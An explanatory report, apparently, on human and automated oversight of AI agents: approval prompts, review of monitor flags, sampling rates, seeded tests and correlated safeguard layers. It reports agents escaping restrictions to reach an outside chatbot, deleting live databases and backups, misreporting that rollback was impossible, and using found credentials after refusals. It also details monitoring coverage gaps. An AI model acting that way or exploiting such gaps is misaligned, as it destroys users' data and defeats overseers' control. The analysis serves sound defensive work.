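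Approving a whole plan lets a user judge the goal and scope of the work at once. In the branch case, the user could object early to a plan to delete all old branches on the shared server. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who approves a plan in Claude Code can then review each edit or let auto mode take over. In auto mode, the detector judges the individual commands, including any the plan did not mention.

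Users reviewing a plan may also defer to the agent, because it has already framed the choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a data analysis and a policy recommendation. Several decisions had two defensible options, and a separate coin flip for each determined which one the agent would favour. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and people might resist a harmful proposal more. But nobody has yet put a dangerous step into a plan, as Anthropic did with its prompts, to measure how many users catch it. An agent that sets out two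 options without recommending one might leave more of the decision to the user.

Anything the user is asked to review should state the consequences of approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, approval was automatic. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. A better prompt in the branch case would be "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, nine of them created by other people". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

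The software should work out these facts from the command and the system, because an agent that misunderstands its task will also describe it wrongly. Longer explanations are not always better. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. A short fact the user can check, such as a list of what will change, is more useful. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But careful developers may do both, so inspecting the lists may not cause the closer review.

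People also need enough time to check each action. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But an enforced delay is unlikely to be enough by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing misses of rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of common targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. Operators could adapt this method by placing known faults among the requests, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms.

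Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes seem to have approved requests because they were tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they agreed. A company that judges staff only on how fast they work gives them a reason to approve. An agent that answers each refusal with a slightly different request also makes refusing more work than approving. In the simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who could repeat requests without limit always got approval, while limits on repeated requests cut the success rate to between 45% and 60%.

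People can also intervene by interrupting an agent while it works. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Interrupting can prevent further damage from an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it comes too late if a single command wipes a database.

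## How much agent activity can people review after the detector has flagged it?

Reviewing flagged runs takes less work than approving every action, because people read only what a detector flags. It works only if they can keep up with the flags. OpenAI and Anthropic both run after-the-fact monitors on the agents their own employees use, and their publications imply that roughly 50 runs a week reach a person at each company.

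### From millions of runs to about 50

OpenAI published figures on its monitor in March 2026, after running it for five months. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model follows a hidden plan of its own.

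Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50 trajectories a week. The review figure comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), estimates what share of all agent activity such reviews represent at two companies.

| | OpenAI, five months to March 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
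|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tens of millions of trajectories | 50–100 million transcripts a week (Apollo's inference) |
| Cases that reached people | About 1,000, or 46 a week | About 50 a week |
| Share that reached people | 0.001–0.01% (Apollo's inference) | 0.00005–0.0001% (Apollo's inference) |

OpenAI's range is wide because the company gave only a vague total. A thousand alerts are 0.01% of 10 million trajectories but 0.001% of 100 million. For Anthropic, Apollo started from the company's statement that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. If that amounts to 100,000 flags a week, the weekly total is 50 to 100 million transcripts, and people review about one in every one or two million. The figures are good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but they cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and mix transcripts with trajectories, which may not be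 the same unit.

The monitors themselves don't read everything either. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
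| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic sensibly concentrates its monitoring on the agents its employees use most, but the worst cases can happen elsewhere. The cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If transcripts are picked independently at that rate, the chance of picking at least one from an incident with 100 transcripts is 18%.

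Human review of a tiny share of transcripts can be enough. If one transcript in 10 million needed a person's attention, Anthropic would have five to ten such cases a week, and 50 reviews would be plenty if the software included those cases among the 50. If there were 200 serious cases a week, people would miss at least 150 however well the software chose. We can't tell from the percentages which situation is closer to the truth, because that depends on how many serious cases there are and how the software picks the 50.

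### The filter between the monitor and the reviewer

Anthropic has a second automated stage that removes false alarms after the monitor flags activity and before a person reviews it. This stage has to discard about 99.95% of the flags to reduce 100,000 to 50. Models also summarise the flagged material. AI control researchers, who study how to prevent untrusted models from causing harm, then review what remains.

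Most of the discarded flags must be false alarms, since serious misbehaviour in one transcript in a thousand would be hard to overlook. But the filter has to be very accurate. Suppose 20 of a week's 100,000 flags deserve a person's attention, and the filter passes 18 of them. To keep the total passed to reviewers at 50, it can pass only 32 of the 99,980 false alarms, or about 0.03%. Auto mode's check, which serves a different purpose, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. A filter with that error rate would send reviewers about 400 false alarms a week.

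An operator whose staff can read only 50 cases must set the filter strictly, and a strict filter discards more real cases. In effect, the size of the review team determines the threshold. This might help explain why two companies with different monitors both end up with about 50 cases a week, though it could be a coincidence.

For whoever suffers the harm, a miss by the filter is as final as a miss by the monitor. Take the agent that deleted branches on a shared server. The monitor might flag the deletion correctly, but if the filter then classifies the flag as a false alarm, nobody warns the colleague whose branches are gone. Like the second stage of auto mode's check, the filter can only add to the misses. If the monitor misses a share m of dangerous trajectories, the filter discards a share f of those the monitor caught, and the reviewer overlooks a share h of those that arrive, the share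 that somebody recognises is

(1 − m) × (1 − f) × (1 − h).

Three successive stages with miss rates of 7%, 20% and 10% together recognise 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 67%, of dangerous trajectories. They miss the other third, although no single stage misses more than a fifth of what it receives.

Summaries can also cause reviewers to miss problems. A summary of the branch case might read "the agent removed old branches as requested", which is accurate but omits that some of the branches belonged to other people. Even a careful reviewer would have no reason to look further. Anthropic uses recursive summarisation, which generally means that a model summarises a long text in pieces and then summarises the results, so a detail reaches the reader only if it is kept in every round.

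How often any of this happens is unknown. Anthropic evaluated its automated monitoring but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Outsiders therefore have some evidence about m in the formula and almost none about f or h. Apollo has an interest here because it tests automated monitors for both companies, but the gap it describes appears in the companies' own statements.

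If an operator keeps the flags that the filter discards, auditors can check a sample of them for dangerous cases discarded by mistake. Ten such cases among 100,000 discarded flags are 500 to 1,000 times more concentrated than ten among 50 to 100 million transcripts, so a sample of the discarded flags is far more likely to include one than a sample of the same size from all the transcripts.

### Minutes to flag, hours to stop

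Even a reviewer who recognises every dangerous case may do so too late. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from review to a remedy. They apply this breakdown to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent got around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later.

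Nearly 90% of those two hours and 48 minutes passed after a person had started looking. An instant flag would have saved only 15 minutes. The reviewer presumably spent the rest of the time working out what the agent was doing and whether to stop it. A better detector wouldn't speed that up much unless its alerts also came with clear explanations. Under OpenAI's rule that staff must pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, the run would have stopped about two hours sooner.

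An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 1,000 actions in two hours and 48 minutes. If it had access to customer records, it could alter many of them in that time.

In one disclosed incident at OpenAI, three minutes passed between flag and review. That is probably quick by most companies' standards, and a single incident can't establish OpenAI's usual response time. Anthropic says its reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Reviews on that schedule can reveal a bad tendency in a model before it affects more work and can help the company repair damage, but they usually come too late to stop the run under review.

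### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

A serious incident may produce many flags at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that generates 5,000. At 50 a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to read them all, and the agents might keep causing harm in the meantime.

The example assumes that all 5,000 flags reach people. Anthropic's monitors already produce about 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%, and at the usual rate the filter would pass two or three of them. The backlog arises only if the filter classifies the new flags as serious and passes them. If the operator tightens the filter to protect the reviewers, the backlog shrinks but people miss more. A surge can therefore delay review or increase misses, and an operator who tracks only the length of the queue won't notice the misses.

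Ordinary flagged cases keep arriving during an incident. If λ new cases arrive each week and reviewers can read μ, where μ is larger than λ, a backlog of B cases takes B / (μ − λ) weeks to clear. With 50 new cases a week and a capacity of 50, the backlog never clears. Doubling capacity to 100 leaves 50 reviews a week for the backlog, so 5,000 cases would take 100 weeks. A capacity of 500 would clear them in about 11 weeks.

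Anthropic's reviewers receive 50 cases a week, but they may be able to read more. Apollo accepts that reviewers could speed up in an emergency but doubts that this would be enough. Reviewers also wouldn't need to read all 5,000 flags before acting. If the flags came from one group of agents, a few might be enough to justify stopping the whole group, and the rest would matter mainly for working out what had happened. This is a good reason to group flags by run and by cause, and to let reviewers stop related runs together. A long queue is most dangerous when it also contains a second, unrelated incident.

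Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments watch for a sudden rise in review times as a sign that a company's human reviewers are under strain. This signal would be easy to misread, because a company could shorten its review times by letting software close more flags. Apollo therefore wants companies to separately report the flags that AI agents resolve without a person.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

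If reviewers read 50 flagged trajectories and find real problems in ten, they learn that a fifth of those flags were correct. But they can't estimate how many dangerous trajectories the detector missed unless someone also examines work that it passed.

The most direct method is to read a random sample of unflagged trajectories. Let r be the share of unflagged trajectories that are dangerous. This is usually far smaller than the detector's miss rate. The chance that n random samples contain no miss is (1 − r)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator needs

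(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the natural logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, so the answer is about 3/r.

| Dangerous share of unflagged work | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Just over a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11.5 years |
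| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | More than 1,100 years |

In the earlier example, the detector missed 17 of the 100 dangerous actions in a million. About 996,000 actions went unflagged, so r is about 17 in a million, which falls between the last two rows. An operator would have to read about 176,000 of those unflagged actions to be fairly sure of finding at least one miss.

The 3/r figure holds only if readers recognise every dangerous case. If they overlook 30%, as the radiologists did with cancers inserted into their normal work, the required number of reviews rises to about 4.3/r. Finding one miss proves that the detector misses some cases, but estimating how often it does so requires finding many more.

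A random sample of unflagged trajectories can still rule out a high rate of dangerous ones. If reviewers read 3,000 and find none that are dangerous, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged trajectories are dangerous, again assuming that reviewers would recognise them. That is useful for a company that has never checked its unflagged work, but at 50 million trajectories a week, almost 50,000 dangerous ones could still go unflagged each week.

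*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows how a small natural sample can give an unreliable detection rate. If 100 items include only two defects, catching or missing one of them changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak's alternative is to draw equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

An operator can sample unflagged work more heavily where dangerous trajectories are likely, even though it can't identify them beforehand. Suppose 10,000 of a million unflagged trajectories scored just below the detector's threshold, and reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 990,000. If they find five dangerous trajectories in the first group, the estimate for that group is 100. If they find none in the second, there could still be nearly 6,000, because 3/500 of 990,000 is 5,940. The sample is good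 for finding misses near the threshold, but reviewers learn little from it about dangerous actions that the detector scored as perfectly safe.

A model can read far more than people can. When Anthropic widened its search for past break-ins to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for a second review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them may be weak evidence that the search would find other kinds of incident.

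In a similar check at OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have escaped notice, according to IT Brief UK. Employee reports are a useful comparison because they don't depend on the monitor, but employees report only what they notice. Employees and the monitor could both miss an agent whose harmful work looked ordinary.

None of these methods reaches activity that nobody recorded. METR estimated in October that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A random sample of monitored trajectories, however large, would leave out the other 6% to 25%.

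Anthropic learned of one unmonitored agent's failure only because of the damage it caused. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also outside monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. An operator could find such gaps before they cause harm by comparing its monitoring logs with a separate record of where agents run, such as the cluster's list of jobs.

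### Seeded tests

Random sampling takes a lot of reading because dangerous trajectories are rare. Reviewers could have to read 176,000 actions to find one miss. In a seeded test, testers instead plant known faults in live or realistic work and count how many are caught. They know where every fault is, so they don't have to search for the misses. If they plant 100 faults and people recognise 80, the estimated miss rate for the whole process is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

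The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray pictures they are checking and measuring how often they spot them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results they don't know in advance, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues cite both as precedents for a test at AI companies, in which testers would insert faults, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity. The test would measure the share of faults that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

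Testers should plant faults across all agent activity, because faults planted only in traffic that the monitor reads would measure its accuracy but not the gaps in its coverage. They should also record which stage misses each fault. Of 100 faults in monitored traffic, for example, the monitor might flag 93, and the filter might pass 74 of those to reviewers, who might recognise 67. The operator would then know that improving the filter, which lost 19 faults, could gain more than improving the monitor, which missed 7. Without that record, the operator would know only that 33 faults got through.

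Seeded tests take up a little review time. If testers plant ten faults a week and eight reach the reviewers, they fill eight of about 50 review slots. The faults also have to be harmless, and someone has to be ready to stop a reviewer from shutting down real work because of a test.

A larger problem is that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so Apollo expects seeded tests to make detection look better than it is. Planted faults also make dangerous cases less rare, and in the radiology experiments people missed fewer targets when targets were more common. This may be good for safety while the tests continue, but the miss rate is then measured on reviewers who see more faults than usual. And testers can plant only faults they have thought of. A good score on planted backdoors wouldn't show that reviewers can recognise an agent that slowly steers a research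 project in the wrong direction.

Even with these weaknesses, seeded tests would replace a guess with a measurement. Apollo has tested the automated checks in Claude Code and Codex this way, but it knows of no published test of the human reviewers who review what such monitors flag.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 three METR staff reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment.

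In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" risk rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

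Their reason for agreeing matters because capabilities are growing quickly. If the risk is low mainly because today's models can't do enough covertly, each stronger model weakens that argument and makes it depend more on monitoring. METR's doubts about the monitoring therefore matter more for future models than for the ones it reviewed.

The reviewers' doubts rest partly on examples in Anthropic's internal version of the report that the company withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic publicly admits that its monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways. It keeps the details out of search engines and training data because a future model might learn them there.

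The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Earlier, in February and March, a METR staff member tested the monitoring more directly by attacking it for three weeks, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

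Anthropic has a good reason to keep those weaknesses secret, but it could publish the share of deliberately planted faults that got past the detector and human review without explaining how they did.

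## How much protection do several layers give together?

If two layers make their mistakes independently, a dangerous action gets past both only as often as the product of their miss rates. A detector that misses 10% of dangerous actions and a reviewer who misses 20% would together miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. For any number of independent layers,

P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

By this rule even poor layers soon add up to a good defence. Four that each miss 30% would together miss less than 1%.

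The rule gives too low a figure when layers tend to miss the same actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the rule to estimate what gets past a set of AI safeguards, warns that an input that fools one model will also fool a judge from the same family. Similarly, if the filter on a model's input can't parse transliterated Telugu, the filter on its output can't either. For two layers, the exact formula is

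P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the layers miss the same actions more often than chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it as

ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 would add 3.6 percentage points and raise the joint miss rate from 2% to 5.6%.

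The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two layers' miss rates, so correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't make it harmful. The second layer helps if it catches anything the first one misses. The joint miss rate equals the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the actions the first one missed. An operator choosing a second layer needs to know its miss rate on those actions, which published miss rates for single detectors don't supply.

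False alarms also add up. If either of two detectors can block an action, and each independently blocks 3% of harmless actions, together they block 5.9%.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explainer from a US government health agency, applies this to surgery on the wrong part of the body. Staff label the X-ray, the surgeon and patient mark the spot together, and someone checks the mark against the medical record. In an emergency, all three precautions can fail together because the patient is unconscious and everyone is in a hurry.

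Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often model it by assuming that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats the other layer too. For two layers with the same miss rate m,

P(both miss) = βm + [(1 − β)m]².

If m is 10% and β is zero, the layers together miss 1%. If β is 10%, they miss 1.8%, and more than half of those misses come from the shared cause. If β is 50%, they miss 5.3%.

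### What people added to auto mode's check

Anthropic's study of paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command in an approval prompt, makes it possible to calculate a joint miss rate, because the company ran auto mode's check on the same commands. The published totals give all four combinations:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
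| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%. If the misses were independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both. The actual figure was 110 commands, or 10.4%, so the covariance is about 0.9 percentage points. The share missed by both could not have exceeded 11.0%, the check's own miss rate, so the result lies about 60% of the way from independence to complete overlap.

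People caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of the 116 that the check missed. Adding the average tester to the check would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. At their overall rate, people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Six catches out of 116 are enough to suggest that people did worse on the commands the check missed. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from about 2% to 11%, which excludes 13.6%. If the true rate were 13.6%, six or fewer catches would occur less than 1% of the time. But both calculations treat the 116 commands as independent cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, and if most of the 116 were versions of the same few, the evidence is weaker.

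The six cases can't show why the misses overlapped. Some commands may have looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model. Six cases are also too few to identify the kinds of danger that people notice and the check misses, which is what an operator would most like to know.

Participants in the study also didn't review anything a detector had already passed, so the result may not apply to people who know a detector has passed what they are reviewing.

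### What makes layers fail differently

Fixed rules and AI judges seem to make different mistakes. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 rules and several AI models acting as judges on the same 560 dangerous agent actions. The rules look for fixed patterns in an action's text.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
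| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the rules and the judge did about as well as the product rule predicts. The two judges together missed almost five times as many actions as the rule predicts, because each missed about half of the actions the other missed.

To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

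n = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges in the table come to 1.3 layers. Over all the pairs tested, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.8 and 2.1.

Both judges in the table were Claude models. Yang also tried judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek and found no clear advantage in the pairs with reliable records of which model had answered. Varying the developer may still help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But it also found more overlap between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. The benefit of switching developers may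 therefore shrink as models improve.

Even a different type of AI system may not be different enough to catch what the first one misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that both kinds made many of the same errors when grading work against a rubric, possibly because some cases are hard for any judge. Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap in the judges' errors, depending on how difficulty was defined, so the cause remains uncertain.

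Stacking similar monitors can also look better than it is because the stack raises more false alarms. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on harmful chat requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. On one set of 344 requests, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for the single monitor. When Karne let the single monitor flag 1.8% as well, it missed only 116, so most of the pair's apparent advantage came from the extra false alarms. The study tested chat requests rather than agent actions, but the same comparison would be worth making for any second detector.

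Yang's results don't justify assuming that a list of rules will fail independently of other layers. Too few actions got past both the rules and the judges to establish that their misses were independent, and no attacker was adapting to either. Rules also work badly outside the situations they were written for. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they didn't target. Even if it were fully independent of the other layer, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the actions the other missed.

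A detector's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much protection it adds to a system with other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the existing rules, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a person as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so they added no protection to a system that already had those judges.

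The way a study counts referrals can matter even more, because a referral stops a dangerous action only if the person reviewing it rejects it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If the person approved dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 41 of the 47 would go ahead, and the miss rate would be 8.7%.

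### A second detector in live use

A company can find out what a second detector would add by running it alongside the first without letting it block anything. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes such a trial of Nous, a system that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. Nous ran beside an existing rule-based system for at least 11 days and judged 30,204 agent actions.

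Nous flagged 157 actions that the older system had passed as harmless. In most of those the developer checked, the agent read information and then sent it to someone outside the company's trusted group. A rule that checks each step separately has trouble catching this, because reading and sending are both ordinary actions. Nous also wrongly flagged four actions that the older system had correctly allowed.

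This suggests that the second detector found real problems, but the evidence is weak. The system's developer checked only a sample of the 157, knew how Nous had classified each one, and had an interest in Nous being right. An independent reviewer would give a more reliable answer by checking a mix of flagged and unflagged actions without seeing how either system had classified them.

The trial's results also aren't enough to calculate a joint miss rate, because nobody reports having searched the actions that both systems passed. Suppose the 157 were all dangerous. If both systems missed another 50 dangerous actions, Nous would have caught 76% of what the older system missed. If both missed another 1,000, that figure would be about 14%.

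The published figures also suggest that the older system blocked nothing that Nous would have allowed, so keeping it as a second layer would have added little over those 11 days. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of actions and disagreed on about 160, and the 157 and the four false alarms account for all of those disagreements. Zhang and Jiang report that Nous later became the main system.

Layers that use different information can miss fewer actions together than they would if their misses were independent. Nous has one component that judges proposed actions and another that inspects the contents of files and the sequence of steps. In a test with 60 cases of attackers taking over an agent, the first component missed 34 and the second missed 15. If their misses were independent, about 8.5 cases would have got past both, but only four did. The covariance was negative because the second component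 was good at finding attacks hidden in files, where the first was weak.

Zhang and Jiang built that test themselves after tuning the system, so it probably overstates how well Nous works. On 27 tasks from AgentDojo, an independent test set, the whole system caught only four attacks. The second component caught nothing extra, because the attacks worked through tools such as email and bank transfers and left no suspicious files to inspect.

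Auto mode also combines layers that use different information, since its prompt injection detector reads the tool results that its pre-action check doesn't receive. A person who approves commands adds different information only if they know something about the project that the command doesn't show.

### Layers that don't have to recognise danger

Detection and approval both depend on someone or something recognising a dangerous action. Other layers limit harm without making that judgement.

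| Layer | How it reduces harm | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | The system refuses commands the agent has no permission to run | Permitted commands can still do damage, or the agent finds another credential |
| Isolation | A sandbox keeps the agent away from other systems | Anything inside is still at risk, and a connection may be open by mistake |
| Detection | Software blocks or reports actions it judges dangerous | It misjudges the action or never receives it |
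| Approval | A person refuses the action | The person is inattentive or lacks the necessary facts |
| Recovery | Backups restore what was lost, or a delay gives people time to cancel | The agent deletes the backups, the harm is a leak, or nobody notices in time |

Access limits work regardless of why an agent acts. If an agent without permission to delete a table tries to do so, the database will reject the command whether the agent is confused, overeager or following an attacker's instructions. Red Hat, a software company, warns that guardrails become brittle when a model has broad credentials that are always active, because nothing else then prevents a mistake from causing damage.

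Recovery works even when every earlier layer has failed. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three incidents in which agents deleted a live database:

- In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted an application's database during a freeze on changes and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback restored the data.
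- In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database together with its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies.

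In all three cases the data survived because a copy existed where the agent couldn't reach it. Two of the companies had backups that the agent could delete along with the database. If the same credentials let an agent delete both the database and its backups, a single mistake can defeat both the access limits and the recovery plan.

Kaya and colleagues also tested these layers directly by running 22 kinds of mistake by script on four common database systems. With the minimum backups that the vendors recommend, they could undo every loss of protected data. But on two of the systems, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the restore. So restoring data doesn't necessarily remove access that an agent has granted to itself or somebody else.

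Access limits did less well in the trials with live agents. The recommended restricted accounts stopped agents from dropping whole tables, but on most systems agents could still delete individual rows, which many applications need to do. In a later recount of only the original data, excluding an extra backup copy, the restrictions eliminated losses on two systems but made almost no difference on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, between a third and just over half of the loss came from deletions requested by an instruction hidden in the data.

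Some agents also got around the restrictions. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across the password. The agents were all small models, so these rates may not apply to the stronger ones that companies use. Either way, an operator who restricts an agent's account also has to remove other credentials from the places the agent can read.

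Somebody has to know that a restore is needed before it can happen. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents failed to report properly on at least a fifth of the runs in which they did damage, usually because they had run out of steps. An alert from an after-the-fact monitor may therefore be what prompts the restore.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. Leaks fail the last condition, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent design that saves a copy before each destructive action, but it also can't guarantee to reverse effects outside its own system.

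A restore can also destroy good work. When Waghmare and Sufi returned a file to its state before an agent's edit, they lost changes that someone else had made since. Merging the old and new versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, a shop that restores last night's database will lose this morning's orders unless it logged them separately.

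Delaying an action avoids some of these problems because the harm hasn't happened yet. After the PocketOS incident, the hosting provider made deletions take effect only after a delay. In the OpenAI incident where an agent reached an outside chatbot, nearly three hours passed between the action and the end of the run. Staff working at that speed could still cancel a deletion that had a 24-hour delay. Delay is less useful for actions that have to happen quickly, such as stopping a fraudulent payment.

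### A worked example: an agent on a live database

The figures in this example are invented. An agent maintains a company's live database and attempts five dangerous actions a month, or 60 a year. Access limits stop three out of five, which leaves 24 a year. A pre-action check misses 17% of those, or about four, and an approver catches half of the four. Backups then undo 90% of the damage. The lasting harm is

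60 × 0.4 × 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

incidents' worth a year, or one every five years. With an approver who catches only 5%, roughly what Anthropic's testers managed on the commands the check missed, it is about 0.4, or one every two and a half years.

The next table varies one layer at a time, with an approver who catches half. Each cell gives the lasting harm per year.

| Layer | Without it | Weaker version | Stronger version |
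|---|---|---|---|
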